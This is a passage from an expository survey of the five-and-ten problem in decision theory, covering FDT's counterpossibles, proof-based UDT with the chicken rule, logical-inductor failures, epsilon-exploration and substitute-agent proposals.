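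FDT can use this method when the choice enters at only one place. When there are predictors, an FDT agent has to make the same replacement wherever something depends on her function, including in programs that compute it under another name. She needs an account of logical dependence to find those places. FDT's gap is therefore larger than CDT's, but the extra part lies outside the five-and-ten problem.

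Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes the $10", which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, and rejected it because of predictors. A predictor models the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This reason does not apply to the five-and-ten problem, because if a different program replaced the agent and returned 10, the payoff would be $10.

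### Is there a fact to get right?

MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about which function a physical thing computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but they compute the same function in different notation if the foreign sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the answer depends only on how we interpret the symbols, so FDT's advice about a predictor would depend on that too. Worse, most accounts of computation let one physical process run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function, and then she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

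This matters a lot when an agent faces predictors or copies, but less in the five-and-ten problem, where nothing except the agent runs its program. Bentham's Bulldog raises an objection that does apply there, asking how there could be a fact about how other necessary truths would differ if one necessary truth were different. In the two-program version, what each program returns is a necessary truth, so his question becomes "if A returned 10, what would U return?" He concludes that FDT never gives a recommendation.

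He also considers an obvious repair, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm gave a certain output. But this brings back the correlations that FDT is supposed to ignore. Suppose a gene made people more likely to take both boxes, and a predictor looked only at the gene. An agent who learned that her algorithm takes one box would expect to lack the gene and find the money, so she would take one box, although FDT is meant to recommend taking both here.

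Demski accepted that indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT but did not think it was unique to these hypotheticals. Many Bayesians already regard probabilities as subjective, and he thought hypotheticals about logic could be subjective in the same way, though he granted that more indeterminacy is worse than less. He also thought there must be facts about which computation a process runs, because he expected questions such as whether an organism is suffering to depend on them. He thought a good account of computation would have to exclude cases like the US economy.

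*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) defends FDT but concedes that the critics are right about the theory as originally stated. Its author gives up on counterpossibles and on saying when two algorithms are really the same. The two calculators match once their outputs are relabelled, and anyone can write down the relabelling and test it. Nobody has found such a match between a brain and the US economy. This resolves the calculator case, but the revised theory leaves the five-and-ten problem to CDT. The author also warns that an agent that assumed it could always find a match might run into contradictions. In one such case, which resembles Löb's theorem, finding the match would amount to proving that the agent takes an inferior action.

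One could also reply that FDT needs no facts about impossible worlds because hypotheticals are only tools. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper that an agent makes from her beliefs and then throws away. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, similarly holds that a question about a function having a different output makes sense only as a question about our model of the world. To build a consistent alternative, we have to choose which known facts to leave out.

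Treating hypotheticals as tools may avoid the metaphysics, but it makes the choice of hypothetical more important. Yudkowsky and Soares say their formula works with an accurate graph, and it is hard to see what "accurate" means if there is no fact for the graph to match. An agent that assigns $0 to taking the $10 bill has also chosen a way to model its options. Anyone who regards hypotheticals as tools still has to explain why assigning $10 gives the agent a better tool.

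Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, and that we only think there are because we look at decision problems from outside. They argue that calling counterfactuals subjective still doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do something in the real world when they make decisions. People who know they will take the $10 can still say what they would get if they took the $5, and Demski and Garrabrant want to know how.

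## Attempts to define what the untaken action would bring

The agent in the two-program version takes the $5 because it acts on a proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing. Changing the order in which it looks for proofs is enough to prevent this.

### Checking the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. In the notation of the two programs, it works like this:

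```
A():
    for each outcome x, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = a → U() = x":
                return a
    if there was no such proof, return the first action
```

In the five-and-ten problem the best outcome is $10. Suppose the agent considers taking the $5 before taking the $10.

1. It checks whether "A = 5 → U = 10" is provable. If it were, the agent would return 5 at once, and the universe program would return 5 as well. The sentence would then be false. Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so it has no proof of this sentence.
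2. The agent checks whether "A = 10 → U = 10" is provable. It is, because it follows from the text of the universe program. The agent takes the $10.

This agent never rejects an action because of a proof that the action turns out badly. In effect, it repeats the procedure of Fallenstein's agent, which seeks at least $7, for each outcome from best to worst.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Defecting against a cooperator yields 3, mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 3, since both programs do the same thing. It does find a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about the outcome has to establish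 that.

### The chicken rule

An earlier repair, which Nesov found and Slepnev reported in 2011, is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks for each action whether there is a proof that it will not take that action. If there is, it takes the action immediately.

A sound system cannot prove "A ≠ 10", because a proof would make this agent return 10. It therefore cannot prove "A = 10 → U = 0" either, since that statement and the provable "A = 10 → U = 10" together imply A ≠ 10.

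Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proved that one class of simple agents can be guaranteed to behave optimally only by "playing chicken with the universe", which means taking any action they prove they won't take. An agent in this class has a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down each list until it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and records that payoff. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

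If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, it can also prove every sentence of this form for that action, and the agent records the first payoff in the list. Otherwise the agent records the true payoff. So the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry in each list.

Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. If A ≠ 10 is provable, the agent records 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5, which makes A ≠ 10 true. By Löb's theorem, A ≠ 10 is therefore provable, so the agent takes the $5. It would do so even if the other bill were worth a million dollars, because it would stop at the 0 before reaching the million on the list.

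A designer who knows only the actions and the possible payoffs can rule this out only by starting every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any number. An action that the agent provably doesn't take would then look unbeatable, so the agent would take it. This is the chicken rule in another form. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm needs no separate chicken rule, because it already starts with the best outcome for every action.

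Benson-Tilsen had reservations about the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule. But the theorem is some evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs must do something similar.

### An agent that always outputs "Low"

Both repairs, as stated, rely on a halting oracle, an imaginary device the agent can use to check whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do this for every sentence, but Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best choice, not compute it.

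A real program could use limited searches instead. Suppose it accepts proofs about payoffs up to some length, and looks for proofs of "A ≠ 10" up to a little more than twice that length. If a spurious proof about the $10 and the genuine one were both within the payoff limit, joining them would give a proof of A ≠ 10 short enough to trigger the chicken rule. So a sound system has no spurious proof within that limit, as long as the genuine proof is within it. In a complicated universe, the genuine proof may be too long. And where the outcome depends on chance, or on other agents that are themselves searching for proofs about this one, there may be no proof of any payoff.

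A more basic limit is that the algorithm can misidentify the best action available to a program other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a universe that pays 3 for the action High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and a program that always outputs Low. High is the best action available to this program, but Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore also proves "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm evaluates Med before High, it returns Med as the best action.

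When an agent evaluates itself, a proof that Med yields 3 would lead it to take Med and get 2, so a sound system has no such proof. The program that always outputs Low does so regardless of the algorithm's result, so nothing rules out the proof in that case.

The agent that takes the $10 is just as deterministic as such a program, so the objection that the program has no choice to make would apply to that agent too. Soares and Fallenstein do wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. Anyone who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can follow the two steps above and prove that the $10 agent returns 10. They can then prove both "A = 5 → U = 0" and "A = 5 → U = 1,000,000".

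The repair keeps the agent's proof system from ruling out an action before the agent has found the best one. The agent then takes the right bill, but the repair doesn't define what "if A returned 5" means to somebody who knows that A returns 10. Soares and Fallenstein themselves doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalise counterpossibles.

### Never being quite certain

An agent that reasons with probabilities gets 0/0 when it evaluates an action it is certain not to take. The obvious fix is to have the agent assign every action a nonzero probability.

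Demski and Garrabrant point out that being unsure about the situation often doesn't help. Suppose an agent is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and that within this case it has a spurious proof that the $10 would bring nothing. In the other 5% of cases, the $10 bill is good and the $5 bill is worthless. The agent then values the $5 at 0.95 × 5 = $4.75 and the $10 at 0.05 × 10 = $0.50, so it takes the $5.

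If an agent is unsure which action it will take, the probabilities conditional on each action are well defined, but they can still be absurd, as in the Cosmic Ray Problem. The same limitation applies to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent spreads its belief over "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. To keep the probabilities defined for untaken actions, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every action some probability after every possible history. Including one universe where everything happens at random satisfies this requirement.

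However, this isn't enough to make the agent take the $10. Suppose an agent believes in only two universes. In the first, it always takes the $5 and receives $5. In the second, its actions are random and it receives $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability, which is $4 on average. If it takes the $10, it must be in the second universe, so it expects $4. If it takes the $5, it expects between $4 and $5. So it takes the $5, and each time it becomes more confident that it is in the first universe.

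### A market in which some bets never pay out

Another approach gives the agent realistic uncertainty about mathematics, including about its own program. The best-known method is logical induction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a logical inductor as a kind of stock market for sentences of arithmetic. Each day, as a slow process proves more theorems, the inductor sets a price for every sentence, which serves as that sentence's probability. By definition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profit from these prices.

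In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor and faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. Each time, the agent uses the inductor's market prices to calculate the expected payoff given each action, and takes the action with the higher figure. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor with which the agent does not learn to take the $10.

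In this market, one rich trader starts with most of the money, so no other trader can move the prices much. The rich trader spends everything on conditional bets, which are void if their condition isn't met. These bets push the market's prediction to $5 if the agent takes the $5 and to less than $5 if the agent takes the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The rich trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, and it can do the same thing in the next round.

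A market corrects its errors because traders who bet wrongly lose money, but no trader loses money on a wrong belief about an action that the agent doesn't take. Garrabrant describes the problem as untaken actions being unobservable, and regards spurious proofs as another form of it.

In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested adding traders who bet that every action has at least some small probability. Another commenter replied that this wouldn't affect the rich trader. Its bets about the $10 are void unless the agent takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action, so the trader can lose money only if the agent takes the $10 now and then.

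Other commenters noted that proofs could handle this example. If the market gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved and is consistent with simple logical relations between sentences, the agent can use the proof that taking the $10 pays $10. But Garrabrant's example represents decisions where the agent has no such proof and has to generalise from experience.

### Exploring at random

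The natural remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, however it evaluates that action. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the $10. Garrabrant reports that the agent eventually takes the $10 in all but a proportion ε of cases.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration separately and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest making the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of its choice. This resembles the chicken rule but is probabilistic.

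Exploration is risky because an agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore a disastrous action. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that comes from random exploration may well be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may see no point in punishing a one-off. But if the agent concludes that stealing is profitable and adopts it as a normal action, the interviewer will see this and not hire it.

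The agent learned what happens when it steals unpredictably, but it needed to learn what would happen if it were the sort of agent that steals. Garrabrant gives a version with the two bills, in which the agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take the $5. The prediction comes from the agent's own logical inductor, which can't predict when the agent will explore. So whenever the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, and taking the $10 always earns more. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time and misses the large reward.

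In the plain five-and-ten problem, nobody predicts the agent, so taking the $10 by accident brings the same $10 as taking it on purpose. Exploration gives the right answer there, but it means the agent sometimes takes the $5.

### Taking the agent out of its own model

A more direct proposal stops the agent from reasoning about itself when it evaluates its options. In the forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the universe program takes an agent as input. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent constructs a substitute that returns 10 in this situation and otherwise behaves like the original. It then looks for a proof of how much the substitute receives.

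The substitute for the $10 actually returns 10, and the universe pays it $10. The substitute for the $5 gets $5. Both proofs are short, and neither is vacuous. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because what the agent proves about the substitutes doesn't depend on what it then does.

A commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but objected that "it's basically CDT", since swapping in a substitute amounts to Pearl's do-operation. The post acknowledges that the agent can miss a chance to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose its opponent is a program that reads the agent's code and cooperates only if this is what makes the agent cooperate. Each substitute makes a fixed move whatever the opponent does, so the opponent defects against both. The agent therefore expects defection whichever move it makes, and it defects, although these two players could have cooperated. The poster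 replied to the commenter that the aim was to handle very simple decisions, and that one could build other decision theories on the same device.

If the universe program runs its input in two places, the method puts the substitute in both. But it misses copies and predictors that the universe program contains separately, such as a predictor with its own listing of the agent's code. Benson-Tilsen noted in a 2014 paper that searching for proofs about substitute policies would evaluate every action correctly in the universes that paper considers. The paper still uses the harder kind of proof because its goal is to understand agents that can deduce that another program is a copy of them.

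Researchers who study idealised learning agents face the same choice. The standard model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment and treats itself as outside all of them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a variant that uses one universal predictor for both its actions and its observations. The test environment gives a reward equal to the action, as in the five-and-ten problem but with 0 and 1 in place of the two bills. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never comes to assign a reliably high probability to the next reward equalling the action it has just seen.

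This failure differs from a spurious proof because the predictor is wrong about actions the agent does take. It is also a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to one removes the failure in deterministic environments.

Meulemans and colleagues considered two ways of evaluating an action. In the causal version, the agent updates its beliefs about the universe on what it observes but not on what it does. In the evidential version, it updates on both, so its choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. They adopted the evidential version, partly because it lets an agent cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.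 They mentioned FDT as another candidate but left it out, in part because it is hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions.
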